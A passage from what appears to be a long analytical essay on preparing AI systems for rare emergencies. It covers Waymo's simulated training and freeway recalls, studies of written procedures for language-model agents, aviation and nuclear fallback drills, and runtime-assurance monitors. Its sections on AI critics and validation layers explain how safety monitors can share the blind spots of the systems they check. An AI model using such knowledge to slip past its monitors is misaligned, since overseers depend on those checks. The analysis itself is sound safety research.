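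Waymo claims that this prepares its cars for rare situations before they meet them and tests their safety more rigorously. It's plausible that general video would help, since Dreamer 4 learned a lot about unfamiliar Minecraft worlds from video without any record of the players' actions. Waymo's announcement shows what the model can generate, but it doesn't give the number of generated scenes used in training or compare cars trained with and without them.

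Waymo has also built an automated critic, an AI program that looks for bad driving on the road and in simulation. Waymo reports millions of road miles a week and tens of billions of miles in simulation, too many for people to review. The critic checks for safety problems, traffic violations and discomfort, such as harsh braking, which leaves engineers free to study the hardest cases. Waymo says it keeps the critic separate from the driving software so that the software isn't used to evaluate its own driving.

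A critic helps with rare events only if it can detect mistakes that the driving software misses. If both were trained on data in which cones on a freeway rarely marked a closed lane, both might accept a path between the cones. Waymo hasn't published how often its critic misses errors that people later find.

### How real does a generated emergency have to be?

Google DeepMind's Genie 4, which appeared in late October 2026, is the state of the art in general world simulation. It went first to selected testers (Gangwar, 2026, *Google's Genie 4 lets you build worlds that sound and move*). It generates realistic scenes with sound, and users can change events while a scene is running. DeepMind is also trying it in robotics, where a language model writes a plan and Genie 4 simulates the steps.

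Google DeepMind's *Genie 4* page lists several limits that are important for driving. A session lasts about a minute, which is long enough for most traffic emergencies. But objects can change or drift as the scene goes on, the model can't reproduce real places exactly, and accurate interaction between several independent agents is still a research problem. Closed-loop simulation requires such interaction. If the simulated driver behind always leaves room, the software may learn to brake harder than is safe on a real freeway. These limits apply to the general model, and Waymo may have reduced them in the version it adapted from Genie 3 for driving.

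A simulated scene can also look realistic and still teach the wrong response. A generated flood might help a car learn to recognise water, but learning whether to drive through it also requires data on the water's depth and when the tyres would lose their grip, which video seldom provides. The simulated lidar readings must be accurate too, including the gaps that can appear when still water reflects laser pulses away from the sensor. A policy trained in the simulator may exploit any of these errors. Engineers can check a simulated flood against real measurements, but they have very little data for checking a simulated tornado.

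### What the crash comparison measures

Waymo's cars have a good overall safety record. According to the company's own analysis, they were in 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers over more than 270 million driverless miles up to June (*Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans...*, *Fortune*, November 2026). The company puts the reduction in serious crashes at 95% (Rivers, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*).

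Waymo's researchers explained their method in earlier comparisons, including one by Kusano and colleagues in 2025 that covered 56.7 million miles. They divide Waymo's crashes by the miles driven and compare that rate with a human crash rate based on police reports and mileage estimates for the same areas. They adjust the human rate to match the streets where Waymo drives most, and raise it to account for unreported injuries. These adjustments are reasonable, but the result depends on them, and Waymo, which makes them, benefits from a favourable result.

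The comparison measures Waymo's whole service, including its decisions about when and where to drive. If Waymo keeps its cars off a road that may flood, they won't crash there. That caution benefits passengers, but it doesn't show that the software could handle a flood.

### Floods, cones and police

On 20 April 2026, about ten weeks after Waymo had presented its simulated flood, a Waymo car with nobody in it came to a flooded stretch of road with a 40 mph speed limit. According to *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), which Waymo submitted to the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the car detected water that might be too deep to cross, slowed down and drove on.

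Perception therefore worked well enough to identify the danger. The fault could lie in prediction (forecasting what will happen next) or in the priorities the planner uses to weigh one danger against another. We can't tell which from the car's behaviour alone. Suppose the software gave a 5% chance that the water was too deep and set the loss from driving into deep water at 1,000. The expected loss from driving on was then 50, so the car would drive on if the penalty for stopping in a traffic lane was 60. If the true chance was 20%, this was a prediction error, because the expected loss was really 200. It was an error of priorities if 5% was right but the penalty for stopping should have been 20.

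Practice in a simulator with realistic water could correct the 5% estimate but not the wrong penalty. With that penalty, reinforcement learning would teach the car to keep driving, and more practice would make it do so more reliably. Someone would have to change the penalty, as the designers of ACAS X did between rounds of simulation.

Waymo recalled 3,791 vehicles over the flood. As an interim remedy, it used weather controls and map changes to keep the cars away from places and times with a high risk of flooding on faster roads. In May it was still working on a permanent remedy.

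The construction-zone failures began earlier the same month. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) lists one entry into a closed freeway zone in Phoenix on 11 April and five on 19 April, in which the cars failed to recognise signs that a ramp was closed. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had made changes. The seven entries around San Francisco followed on 18 May, when the cars drove between the cones that marked a closed lane. Waymo said the cars had wrongly prioritised avoiding other hazards "and/or" failed to recognise the construction zone.

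A car that detects the cones but swerves past them to avoid a truck needs different training from one that fails to recognise that the lane is closed. DoNews' *世界模型在自动驾驶应用，为什么卡在施工道路？* (2026), a Chinese column on world models and roadworks, makes the same distinction. Waymo addressed both possibilities with new software that recognised construction zones better, gave them more weight against other hazards and slowed the car when it might be in one. The company also improved its advance information about planned closures and arranged more remote help. It began returning to the freeways on 25 June and had updated all 3,871 recalled vehicles by 29 June.

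The problem returned between 1 October and 6 November, when cars entered closed freeway lanes eight times. Wilkins (2026) recounts in *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles* that Waymo updated its software on 6 November to reduce the cars' exposure to closed lanes, but three days later three more drove into lanes closed off with cones. Another car tried to pass police who were holding back traffic, and briefly drove onto the shoulder.

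California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo from the state's freeways on 11 November. Technopolis News' *California orders Waymo to halt freeway rides nationwide* (2026) reports that the department acted because the entries had continued despite an earlier restriction and the corrections after May. The department called them an imminent hazard to public safety. Waymo then stopped freeway rides everywhere, and on 19 November it filed a recall of 4,488 vehicles. At the end of the month, Rivers reported that Waymo still had no fix beyond keeping the cars off freeways.

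Waymo filed another recall the same day because of a collision described in Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026). A car was following a police officer's directions at an intersection when something temporarily blocked its view of the officer. Waymo had finished updating the software by 6 November. School buses have been a problem for longer. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) concerns cars that stopped or began to stop for a school bus, then drove on while the bus's red lights were still flashing or its stop arm was out. In November 2026, NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the software update for this problem had failed, because most of the violations it knew of happened after the update.

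The public record supports a partial diagnosis of each failure.

| Failure | Where the evidence points | What remains unclear |
|---|---|---|
| Flooded road, April | Prediction or priorities, since the car detected the water | Whether it misjudged the danger or weighed it wrongly |
| Ramp closures in Phoenix, April | Perception | Whether the cars missed the signs or misunderstood them |
| Cones near San Francisco, May | Perception, priorities or both | Which fault affected which car |
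| Closed lanes, October and November | Perception and possibly planning | Why the June update wasn't enough |
| Police holding back traffic, November | Any part of the system | Whether the car understood what the police were doing |
| Officer directing traffic | Memory of an instruction after losing sight of the officer | Whether the car forgot the instruction or judged that it had ended |
| School buses | Planning or priorities, since the cars usually responded to the bus at first | Why they moved off early, and why an update didn't stop it |

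The record doesn't show whether poor simulation caused the autumn failures. Waymo may never have practised these particular closures, or may have practised them in a simulator that left out whatever confused the cars. It may also have found the weakness and judged it acceptable. The June update may have helped even though failures followed it. The fleet was growing, and if the cars passed many more closures in the autumn, they could have entered a smaller share of them while the number of entries stayed high.

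### How a safe fleet can keep making the same mistake

An average crash rate mostly reflects common situations. Suppose, for illustration, that human drivers had four injury crashes per million miles. Over 270 million miles they would have 1,080 such crashes, and a fleet with 82% fewer would have about 194. Waymo's report on the construction-zone recall lists 13 entries in April and May. If each had caused an injury crash, the fleet's total would have risen to 207 and the reduction would have fallen from 82% to 81%.

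Waymo reported no collisions or injuries from the autumn entries, so they wouldn't affect an injury rate. They were still dangerous, because people on foot may be working behind the cones. Deaths are too rare for the comparison to measure that risk. At the recent US rate of about 1.2 deaths per 100 million miles, human drivers would cause roughly three deaths in 270 million miles, and only a small fraction of such deaths involve road workers.

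A more useful measure would be the number of wrong entries divided by the number of closures the cars encountered. Eleven entries in about six weeks would be a poor result if the cars had passed 500 closures and a much better one if they had passed 500,000. Waymo could count these encounters. A fair comparison would also need the rate for human drivers, who sometimes drive into closed lanes too.

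### Finding out whether generated practice works

As a simple first check on realism, Waymo could run the software that failed in October through generated versions of the same closures. If it drove correctly in all of them, the simulator would be missing something that mattered on the real road. Boeing's tests of the 737 MAX had that weakness, since they reproduced the stabiliser's movement but not the false sensor reading. If the old software failed in the simulator too, engineers could change one feature at a time, such as the spacing of the cones or the presence of a truck alongside, to find the cause.

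Waymo can't show that practice fixes a failure just by reproducing the failure. It would need to train two copies of the same software for equally long, one with generated closures and one with extra simulation of ordinary driving. Training a third copy on reconstructions of real closures would show whether invented scenes add anything. Engineers would then test all three on real closures that weren't used to build the simulator or train the software. They could do most of this testing on a closed track, with cones in arrangements new to the software.

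The test would have to be large if errors are rare. Suppose the software enters one closed lane in every 100 it meets, and generated practice halves that rate. An experiment with an 80% chance of detecting the difference would need about 4,700 closures for each version. If the software starts at one error in 10,000, the experiment would need about 470,000 closures for each version. Engineers can make the experiment smaller by choosing difficult closures, but then it no longer measures how often the cars fail in normal service.

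Such an experiment should also measure how the car drives in other situations. A car that stopped at every stray cone would never enter a construction zone, but other cars might hit it from behind. DoNews describes research this year by Shuo Feng of Tsinghua University and colleagues at the University of Michigan on a "seesaw effect," in which safety training improves a driving model in some situations and makes it worse in others. They propose selecting the most informative training cases instead of just adding more failures.

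The column also describes World Engine, by a team from the University of Hong Kong, Huawei and Tsinghua. World Engine finds dangerous moments in real driving records, rebuilds them as interactive scenes, and generates variations in which the traffic behaves differently. The driving software then practises in these scenes by reinforcement learning. This resembles the varied practice that helped Landman's pilots. Engineers can also check each scene against real data, because it starts from something that happened. World Engine can't supply an event that no car has come close to, and a model with general knowledge from video might do better there.

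Controlled results so far are stronger for perception than for driving. In *Cosmos-Drive-Dreams* (2025), NVIDIA researchers added generated driving videos to real training data and found that this improved the detection of lanes and objects, including in conditions that the real data seldom covered. Better detection might have helped the cars that missed the ramp signs in Phoenix, but it would have helped the car in the flood less because that car had already detected the water.

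## Do written procedures help agents built on language models?

An agent built on a language model can read instructions while it works, so a person can give it a new emergency procedure by writing a page of text. Waymo, by contrast, has to update its software to change how its cars respond to a closed lane.

Suppose a language-model agent looks after an online shop, and customers suddenly can't pay. The agent can decide what to do in four ways. It may restart the payment service because of a tendency that training left in the model's weights, which works much like a habit. It may load a written guide to payment failures, which is a checklist. It may search a record of past failures and repeat what worked last time, as in Lengyel and Dayan's episodic control. Or it may read the system's logs and reason about the cause, which is planning.

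The third source exists only if someone builds it. *A Self-Defining Operator for Distributed Applications* (2026) points out that an engineer who has seen a kind of fault before goes straight to the likely cause, while current agents start each incident with no memory of earlier ones. Written guides, by contrast, are already common because engineers have long written them for each other.

### How an agent finds the right page

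A common format for such guides is the skill, which Anthropic's *Equipping agents for the real world with Agent Skills* (2025) describes. A skill is a folder containing a file of instructions and sometimes scripts and reference documents. The agent reads it in stages:

1. When it starts, it sees only the name and a short description of each installed skill.
2. If a skill looks relevant to the task, it reads the full instructions.
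3. It opens the other files only if it needs them.

Anthropic's skill for PDF documents, for example, keeps its advice on forms in a separate file, so an agent with no form to fill in never reads it. The skill also includes a script that lists a form's fields, which the agent can run without reading its code.

A crew chooses a checklist in much the same way, but an alert often names the checklist for the crew, whereas the agent has to match a skill's description to the situation on its own. If it has misjudged the fault, it will probably open the wrong skill, the way many of Au's pilots chose the wrong checklist. A script carries out a whole sequence of steps the same way every time, so the agent can't skip a step by accident, but it also has less chance to notice a step that makes no sense.

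### Skills written by people and by models

*SkillsBench* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested skills on 87 professional tasks, most of which would take a human specialist between one and four hours. The skills explained how to do a type of task but weren't allowed to contain the answer to the one in the test. The study used 18 agents, each combining a language model with a harness, the software that gives the model its tools and files. Every agent tried every task three times with the skills and three times without, and automatic tests marked the results.

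Human-written skills raised the average success rate from 33.9% to 50.5%. All 18 agents improved, by 4.1 to 25.7 percentage points. One task was to work out which river stations were at risk of flooding. Without a skill, agents made up their own statistical methods and succeeded in 1.9% of runs. The skill named the method that US government hydrologists use and the functions that compute it, and the success rate rose to 68.5%.

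The average gain is probably larger than most users would see. Li and colleagues rejected tasks that agents could solve without guidance, and they chose unusually good skills, which averaged 10.1 on a 12-point quality scale, compared with 6.2 for public skills. They also gave each agent only the few skills that went with its task, so the test gives little evidence about how well agents choose from a large library. They did not compare the skills with irrelevant text of the same length, so some of the gain could in principle come from the extra text alone.

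For three of the agents, Li and colleagues added a condition in which the model wrote the skill itself. It wrote the skill in one session, without solving the task, and then tried the task in a new session with only the finished files.

| Agent | No skill | Skill written by the model | Skill written by people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code with Opus 4.7 | 43.0% | 34.9% | 61.2% |
| Codex with GPT-5.5 | 46.8% | 35.5% | 66.5% |
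| Gemini CLI with Gemini 3.1 Pro | 36.0% | 24.5% | 60.8% |

Some of this loss was unrelated to the quality of the advice. Li and colleagues examined 12 runs with Codex and Gemini CLI, and in 10 of them they found no sign that the agent had found the skill in the second session. In one Claude Code task, the agent spent the whole run writing the skill and never produced an answer.

Other skills presented wrong information as fact. One gave a 3D scan's units as millimetres and included a script to convert them. In both runs, the agent used the script and reported a mass wrong by a factor of about 1,000. Li and colleagues later changed the marking to accept the millimetre reading as well, so the task was partly to blame, but the agent still hadn't checked the instruction.

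*SoK* (2026) summarises an earlier version of the benchmark, which had 86 tasks and seven agents. In that version, skills written by the model lowered the success rate by only 1.3 points, so the size of the harm seems to depend on the set-up. These skills showed no average benefit in either version.

Engineers test a checklist before crews rely on it, whereas these models had to write their skills without solving the task. Testing seems to make a large difference. *Skill∞* (2026) starts from a generic skill and improves it automatically. On SkillsBench, its agent succeeded 60.7% of the time, compared with 56.4% with human-written skills, 45.5% with none and 42.9% with skills the model simply wrote for itself. A model can therefore write a good procedure if it has a way to find out what works, which for a rare emergency would usually mean a simulator.

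### Procedures that don't fit, and steps that agents skip

Human-written skills lowered the average success rate on 13 of the 87 tasks. The largest drop was 7.4 points, or four runs out of 54, so any single drop could be due to chance. But when Li and colleagues compared runs with and without the skill, they found the same few problems recurring. Some skills led the agent to use an elaborate method when a simple one would have worked. Others replaced a better approach that the agent would have taken by itself, or sent it to a tool that it couldn't fix when something went wrong. The skills presented one correct method without explaining when not to use it, like the engine checklist on US Airways flight 1549.

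The longest instructions also helped least. Tasks with the shortest skills gained 19.0 points and tasks with skills of standard length gained 21.5, but the five tasks with the longest skills gained only 0.7. Each length was tested on different tasks, so length may not be the cause.

An agent can also have the right procedure and fail to follow it. *StepFly* (Mao, Li and colleagues, 2025) studied 92 guides that nine Microsoft teams use to diagnose faults in online services. Most have 5 to 15 steps. In one guide, for a partly unavailable service, the engineer looks up the most common error in a list of known problems. If it isn't there, the engineer checks whether a recent code change caused it, then whether another service is at fault, and finally calls in a colleague.

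Agents that worked through such guides in the ordinary way skipped steps or took them out of order. They also had trouble with the guides' database queries, which average about 27 lines. Sometimes they ignored the query provided and wrote their own, or left out a condition.

*StepFly* takes these decisions away from the model. Before any fault occurs, it turns the guide into a chart of which steps depend on which, and stores each query as a template with blanks to fill in. During the fault, a scheduler hands out a step only when the steps before it are complete. This succeeded about 94% of the time with GPT-4.1 and about 84% with a smaller version of the model, well ahead of the other methods Mao and colleagues tried. These rates measure how well the agent carries out a guide, so if the guide is wrong, the agent will carry out the wrong steps more reliably.

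Guides do go wrong. *FixItFlow* (2026) notes that many contain outdated commands or missing steps, and that they are often insufficient in severe incidents.

### Diagnosing computer outages

Like an aircraft emergency, a large outage is rare, gets worse by the minute, and may first show symptoms far from its cause.

The largest reported effect of written procedures comes from an early study, *Flow-of-Action* (Pei, Wang and colleagues, 2025). The researchers caused 90 faults in a test version of an online shop, such as overloaded processors and lost network traffic, and scored an agent on identifying each fault's location and type. The agent averaged 54% with written procedures and 15% without them. It scored 28% when it had the procedures but no instructions on how to choose and run them, so much of the benefit depended on those instructions.

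The agent found a procedure by comparing a description of the fault with the procedures' names, and ignored matches that were too weak. If nothing matched, the model wrote a new procedure, using the existing ones as examples. Pei and colleagues describe one result, for a disk fault, as imprecise but pointing in the right direction. The 15% figure comes from GPT-3.5 Turbo, a very weak model by current standards. The 90 faults were of only nine types, so no type was rare in the test.

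Evidence from a working system is more modest. In *Diviner*, Ghosh, Liu and colleagues (2026) describe an agent that investigates outages at Meta. They tested the same Claude model on past incidents with and without the Diviner harness, which supplies written procedures, records of earlier outages and rules about what counts as evidence. The harness raised the score for finding the exact cause by 11 percentage points (95% confidence interval 3 to 20), to 30%, and halved the time taken. The test didn't separate the procedures from the rest of the harness, so they may account for only part of the improvement.

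In daily use, engineers ended outages about 52% faster with Diviner's help in groups whose experts had written procedures for it, and 0% to 10% faster in groups without them. This is consistent with the idea that the procedures matter, but groups that write them may also differ in other ways.

Ghosh and colleagues also looked at what carries over from one outage to the next. In every incident in one group, a service began rejecting requests and its processes kept crashing. The cause could be a failure in another service, a software change, or a burst of test traffic, so a guide that recorded the previous cause would often have been wrong. The useful checks stayed the same, such as comparing the time of the first crash with the time of recent changes. The engineers therefore wrote down the checks, and after several rounds of revision, Diviner could trace later incidents of this kind to their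 source within minutes.

This suggests that a procedure for a rare event should include steps for distinguishing between possible causes before any steps for fixing the problem. It should also explain how to interpret a failed check. If a search for errors times out, the agent has learned nothing about whether there were errors, but a careless agent may conclude there were none.

A procedure without a model to interpret it does poorly when the evidence is messy. *SRE-Marathon* (2026), a test of agents that keep computer services running, includes for comparison a simple rule table that assigns a cause to each alert, runs one repair, and closes the incident if the repair ran successfully. *LEGION* (2026) made a similar comparison for security investigations, where a few signs of an attack are mixed in with much innocent activity. Language-model agents found significantly more of the evidence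 than fixed playbooks did, and tripling the amount of innocent but suspicious-looking activity made little difference to them.

Together, these studies support giving an agent a procedure it can depart from, rather than using a model or a procedure alone. They are less clear about how freely the agent should depart from it. Diviner lets its agent revise the investigation as evidence comes in, while *StepFly* makes its agent follow the guide's order. The stricter approach suits faults that the guide definitely covers.

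### When there is only one attempt

Most of these success rates are averages over many runs. An agent in a real emergency gets only one run, and a model that can solve the problem may still fail then.

Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity's First Exam*, measured how often this happens with 544 questions that people find easy, such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in groups of four close variants. The five best of the 18 models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try. They scored 100% if one success within a group was enough, but averaged 86% when they had to answer every variant correctly on every try.

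In roughly one group of questions in seven, a model that could find the right answer didn't do so consistently. If the errors had all come from a few groups that the models could never answer, the last figure would have stayed close to 97%.

The 100% figure doesn't apply to an emergency, because an agent that has deleted the wrong database can't undo the deletion by trying again. The single-try figure is more relevant, but a real response has many steps. An agent that gets each of ten steps right 97% of the time, with independent errors, completes all ten only 74% of the time. The 86% figure matters most for testing. An agent that succeeds in one rehearsal of an outage may still fail when a different server goes down, so engineers need to repeat the rehearsal and vary its details.

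These scores don't transfer directly to outages. Each question was based on one that at least one model had answered wrongly, and 73% of the wrong answers involved visual perception, whereas an agent diagnosing an outage works mostly with text and numbers. Extra reasoning also helped models more on text. But agents have a similar problem on longer tasks. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) evaluated 15 models on two sets of tasks and found that large gains in ability brought only small gains in reliability. Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker* reports moderate improvement in highly structured settings and barely any in open-ended ones.

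Written procedures might help by giving the agent the same steps each time, especially if a script performs the steps that must not vary. A direct test would count the tasks an agent passes on every run, with and without a procedure, instead of comparing average success rates.

### Will the gains carry over to rare events?

The SkillsBench results give some reason to expect written procedures to help agents in rare emergencies. Skills improved results most in natural science, by 28.8 points, and least in mathematics and software engineering, by 9.7 and 11.6 points. Li and colleagues attribute this to training data, which covers mathematics and software well but contains fewer specialised scientific procedures. Rare emergencies are also scarce in training data, so a good procedure should help a lot.

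A good procedure may not exist for an agent to follow. *Human-in-the-Loop Runbook Improvement with Agentic Support Automation* (2026) observes that no guide can list every variation of an incident and every way to resolve it. In *Exploring LLM-based Agents for Root Cause Analysis* (2024), an agent followed a team's guide and corrected its own mistakes, but the team's more complex incidents had no single guide with clear steps.

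Whether to use an imperfect guide depends on how often it fits. Suppose an agent diagnoses 40% of faults without a guide, 70% with one that fits and 30% with one that doesn't. Using the guide is better on average if it fits more than a quarter of the time. If a bad fit cut the success rate to 10%, the guide would have to fit more than half the time. The tests so far mostly measure how well agents do with a guide that fits, because the test designers chose procedures to suit the tasks.

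*Cloud-OpsBench* (2026) lists as an open question whether experience with one type of fault helps an agent investigate another. Researchers could find out by writing procedures for some types of fault and testing agents on types the procedures leave out. They would need to compare these agents with agents that have no procedures, because a procedure for the wrong fault could do harm.

### Do stronger models need procedures less?

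Fifteen of the agents in SkillsBench used the same harness, OpenHands, which makes their models easier to compare. The averages below group these agents by how well they did without skills.

| Success rate without skills | Number of models | Average gain from skills |
|---|---|---|
| Below 25% | 3 | 13.2 points |
| 25% to 35% | 8 | 19.3 points |
| Above 40% | 4 | 10.6 points |

Models of middling ability gained most from written procedures. Weak models may be unable to carry out the instructions, and strong ones already know some of what they contain. For example, *SkillLearnBench* (2026) describes a travel-planning skill that mainly explained how to use some scripts, which a capable agent could learn by reading the scripts themselves.

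But the gain also depends on the harness. Opus 4.7 gained 11.1 points in OpenHands and 18.2 in Claude Code, and GPT-5.5 gained 15.8 in OpenHands and 19.7 in Codex. Both were among the strongest models tested, so a small gain doesn't always mean a model had no use for the skill. Much stronger models have come out since, and they probably need less general advice.

Even agents built on strong models will still need facts that they can't work out from general ability. A model may be able to list every common way for a payment system to fail, but it can't deduce that a particular shop's backup server has been out of service since Tuesday. It has to look that up or read it in a procedure that someone has kept up to date.

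## What should an agent do when it trusts neither its plan nor its stored responses?

A pilot may face a failure that fits no checklist and has no convincing explanation. Burian and colleagues point out that airline crews rarely, if ever, practise handling such failures, because simulator exercises nearly always come with a checklist and the checklist usually works.

The pilot can still use a fallback, a simple action meant to keep the situation safe while an agent works out what is happening or gets help. A fallback is also a stored response. It has to suit many possible causes, so that the agent can start it before knowing which one it faces, but it doesn't have to solve the problem.

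A fallback gives the agent more time to plan by reducing the loss from each second of delay. In the earlier example with a stored response that is right 95% of the time, planning is worth 40, so at a loss of 10 per second the agent should plan for at most 4 seconds. If carrying out a fallback uses up 5 of that 40 but cuts the loss to 0.5 per second, the limit rises to 70 seconds.

### Flying without an airspeed reading

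Airliners measure their speed with pitot probes, small tubes that face into the oncoming air. Ice, dust, volcanic ash or an insect's nest can block them. The pilots then can't tell from their instruments whether the aircraft is about to stall or is flying fast enough to damage itself.

For a given weight, altitude and flap setting, the nose angle and engine power largely determine how fast an aircraft flies. Pilots normally adjust both until the airspeed is right. When they can't trust the airspeed, they set a known angle and power, which keep the speed within a safe range without anyone measuring it. SmartCockpit's *A340 Unreliable Speed Indication*, a set of training slides, gives these memory items for the Airbus A330 and A340:

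| Stage of flight | Nose angle | Engine power |
|---|---|---|
| Just after take-off | 15° up | Maximum |
| Later, below about 10,000 feet | 10° up | Climb power |
| Above about 10,000 feet | 5° up | Climb power |

The drill works whatever has blocked the probes, because it doesn't use their readings. A 2007 article in Airbus' *Safety First* magazine tells pilots to apply the memory items if they have any doubt about the airspeed and the flight may be in danger. They then level off and look for the faulty sensor. If they can't identify it, they can fly the rest of the way using tables of angles and power settings. The article also warns against rejecting a suspect sensor by instinct, since two or even all three may give the same wrong reading.

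The drill only helps if pilots start it. On Air France 447, the two pilots in the cockpit announced that they had lost their airspeed readings, but neither called for the procedure. Approximate settings can be enough, though. On 18 July 2018, a Malaysia Airlines A330 took off from Brisbane with covers on all three airspeed probes. The Australian Transport Safety Bureau (ATSB) found that the crew began troubleshooting without completing the memory items. They held the nose about 13° up at first and later about 9°, with power one setting below maximum, and the aircraft never came close to stalling. But the night was clear and the wind light, and the same settings might have left less margin in a storm.

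The crew climbed to 11,000 feet and circled while they worked through the written procedure. It led them to shut off all three air-data systems, a step that pilots can't reverse until after landing. Before taking that step, the two pilots swapped roles to cross-check it. Shutting off the systems brought up a backup display of the safe speed range but disabled the nose-wheel steering and the normal way of lowering the wheels. The crew landed about an hour after take-off, and nobody was hurt.

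Better instruments can make the drill less necessary. Airbus's *Airspeed information, whatever the conditions* (2025) describes a system that identifies a faulty sensor and discards its readings. If all the probes are wrong, the system calculates a backup airspeed from other sources, which can include the engines.

### Treating the symptom before the cause

Nuclear plants adopted a similar approach after the accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania on 28 March 1979. A relief valve stuck open and let cooling water escape. A control room light suggested that the valve had closed, and a gauge seemed to show plenty of water, so the operators cut back the emergency supply. Part of the reactor core melted. The President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island concluded that mechanical faults had started the accident and human errors had made it much worse.

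The procedures of the time were organised by cause. Lochbaum (2016) explains in *Severe Accident Management Guidelines for Nuclear Plants* that workers had to diagnose the accident before they could tell which steps to follow. Even a correct diagnosis didn't help them much if the equipment named in the procedure had failed.

Newer procedures start from symptoms. If the water around the core is too close to boiling, for example, the operators add more, whether it is escaping through a broken pipe, a stuck valve or a leaking tube. Guidelines for Westinghouse reactors list six conditions to check in order of urgency, beginning with whether the nuclear chain reaction has stopped and whether enough heat is leaving the core. Operators can protect the core before they find the cause, but they still look for it because some later steps depend on it. If a tube in a steam generator is leaking, for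 instance, they have to isolate that generator.

Burian's proposed checklist for an aircraft that rolls or turns by itself would work the same way, since its first steps wouldn't depend on the cause.

A symptom alone can determine the response only if one action suits all its likely causes. Giving extra fluid for low blood pressure, for example, can save a patient who is bleeding but harm one whose heart is failing. When two causes need opposite treatments, the procedure has to begin with a quick way to tell them apart.

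### How an agent can detect unfamiliar situations

A program can train several neural networks for the same job and compare their answers. If an action consists of several numbers, such as a nose angle and a power setting, Labiosa and Hanna measure the networks' disagreement in situation s as

u(s) = Σⱼ Varᵢ(μᵢⱼ)

Here μᵢⱼ is the value that network i outputs for number j. The formula computes the variance of each number across the networks and adds these variances. Suppose five networks each output only a nose angle, and the agent uses its fallback when the disagreement exceeds 10.

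| Situation | Angles chosen, in degrees | Disagreement | Does the agent use its fallback? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary climb | 4, 5, 5, 5, 6 | 0.4 | No |
| Unfamiliar engine fault | −10, 0, 5, 10, 15 | 74 | Yes |
| Blocked airspeed probe in a climb | 12, 12, 13, 12, 13 | 0.24 | No, although all five are wrong |

In the last row, the blocked probe has trapped air at the pressure it had at a lower altitude. As the aircraft climbs, the outside pressure falls, so the airspeed reading rises even if the true speed is steady. All five networks learned from flights with working probes, in which a rising reading meant the aircraft was speeding up, so they all raise the nose to slow it down. They agree more closely than in an ordinary climb.

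A Boeing 757 autopilot made this mistake in 1996. According to Burian and colleagues, a blocked probe gave it false readings, and it commanded the nose 18 degrees up while the automatic throttle moved to very low power. Warnings that the aircraft was both flying too fast and stalling confused the crew. The aircraft crashed, killing all 189 people on board.

Sensors can also give the same wrong reading. Airbus computers compare three airspeeds and reject the one that differs from the other two. *Pitot Probes Obstruction on Ground* (Urdiroz, 2006) reports that dust and insect nests have sometimes blocked two probes in the same way, in which case the computers reject the only correct reading.

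Prediction error can reveal some faults that disagreement misses. Here it means the gap between what the agent's world model predicted and what the agent observed, not an error in expected reward. Given the aircraft's weight, nose angle and power, the model would predict a fairly steady speed in the climb, so a reading that rose by 60 knots would stand out. Airbus lists this kind of mismatch among the signs of unreliable airspeed. The error doesn't show whether the sensor, the aircraft or the model is at fault, but the agent can start a fallback without knowing which. The check fails if the model was trained on readings with the same fault.

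An agent can also monitor its progress. If it has restarted a shop's payment service three times and customers still can't pay, its diagnosis is probably wrong, even if its networks agree and every restart went as predicted. A lack of progress takes time to show, so monitoring is more useful for a slow problem with reversible steps than for an engine failure at 500 feet.

Any of these signals will cause false alarms, which are a bigger problem when emergencies are rare. Suppose a monitor detects 99% of emergencies but also raises an alarm on 1% of ordinary flights. If one flight in 100,000 has an emergency, the monitor raises about 1,000 false alarms for each real one. If the fallback prevents a loss of 100,000 units in a real emergency, the monitor is worth having only if each unnecessary fallback causes a loss of less than about 99 units. An agent can therefore use a more sensitive trigger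 when an unnecessary fallback does little harm.

### A simple controller behind a complex one

Engineers can build the trigger and the fallback into a machine, an approach called runtime assurance. Lui Sha described a standard design, the Simplex architecture, in 2001. *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025) applies it to systems that use deep learning. It works like this:

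1. A complex controller, such as a neural network, proposes an action.
2. A monitor checks whether the action would keep the system within its safety limits and leave a simpler controller able to keep it there.
3. If it would, the system carries out the action.
4. If it wouldn't, the simpler controller takes over and brings the system to a safe state.

*Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) explains that the simple controller only has to maintain or recover safety, rather than do the complex controller's job, so engineers can make it simple enough to verify. A car's simple controller, for example, might only brake while keeping the car in its lane.

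The monitor has to switch to the simple controller while that controller can still succeed. Suppose a car travels at 20 metres per second, can slow by 5 metres per second every second, and checks for obstacles every half second. It needs 40 metres to stop and may travel 10 metres before its next check, so the simple controller should take over when a stationary obstacle is 50 metres away. Verification guarantees safety only while its assumptions hold. On a wet road where the car slows by only 3 metres per second every second, it needs 67 metres to stop, and a monitor designed for a dry road would switch too late.

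The two controllers and the monitor can also share a fault. *GURU* (2026) notes that the main worry about simultaneous failures in nuclear plants' digital systems is a software fault present in every identical copy. The established defence is to use systems with different designs. On the 757, different software wouldn't have been enough if every version had read the same blocked probe.

Waymo's cars have a safeguard like this. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a separate validation layer in the car that checks the paths the driving model generates. In 2026 Waymo added that the layer tests every proposed path against physical limits and traffic law, and blocks any that breaks a limit or risks a collision. Srikanth Thirumalai, who heads Waymo's onboard software, explained in Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026) that even the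 best AI models still make things up, and a car can't "hit refresh" after a bad decision.

The layer uses AI itself, unlike the simple verified monitor in the original Simplex design. It may also share some of the driving model's mistakes, because in Waymo's 2025 description, the part of the model that generates the car's paths also produces signals for checking them. If the car doesn't recognise that a row of cones closes a lane, a path between the cones could look both physically safe and legal. Whatever the cause, the layer didn't prevent the lane entries that led to Waymo's recalls. Waymo's descriptions don't give the number of paths the layer rejects, which would help show how much protection it adds.

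### When stopping makes things worse

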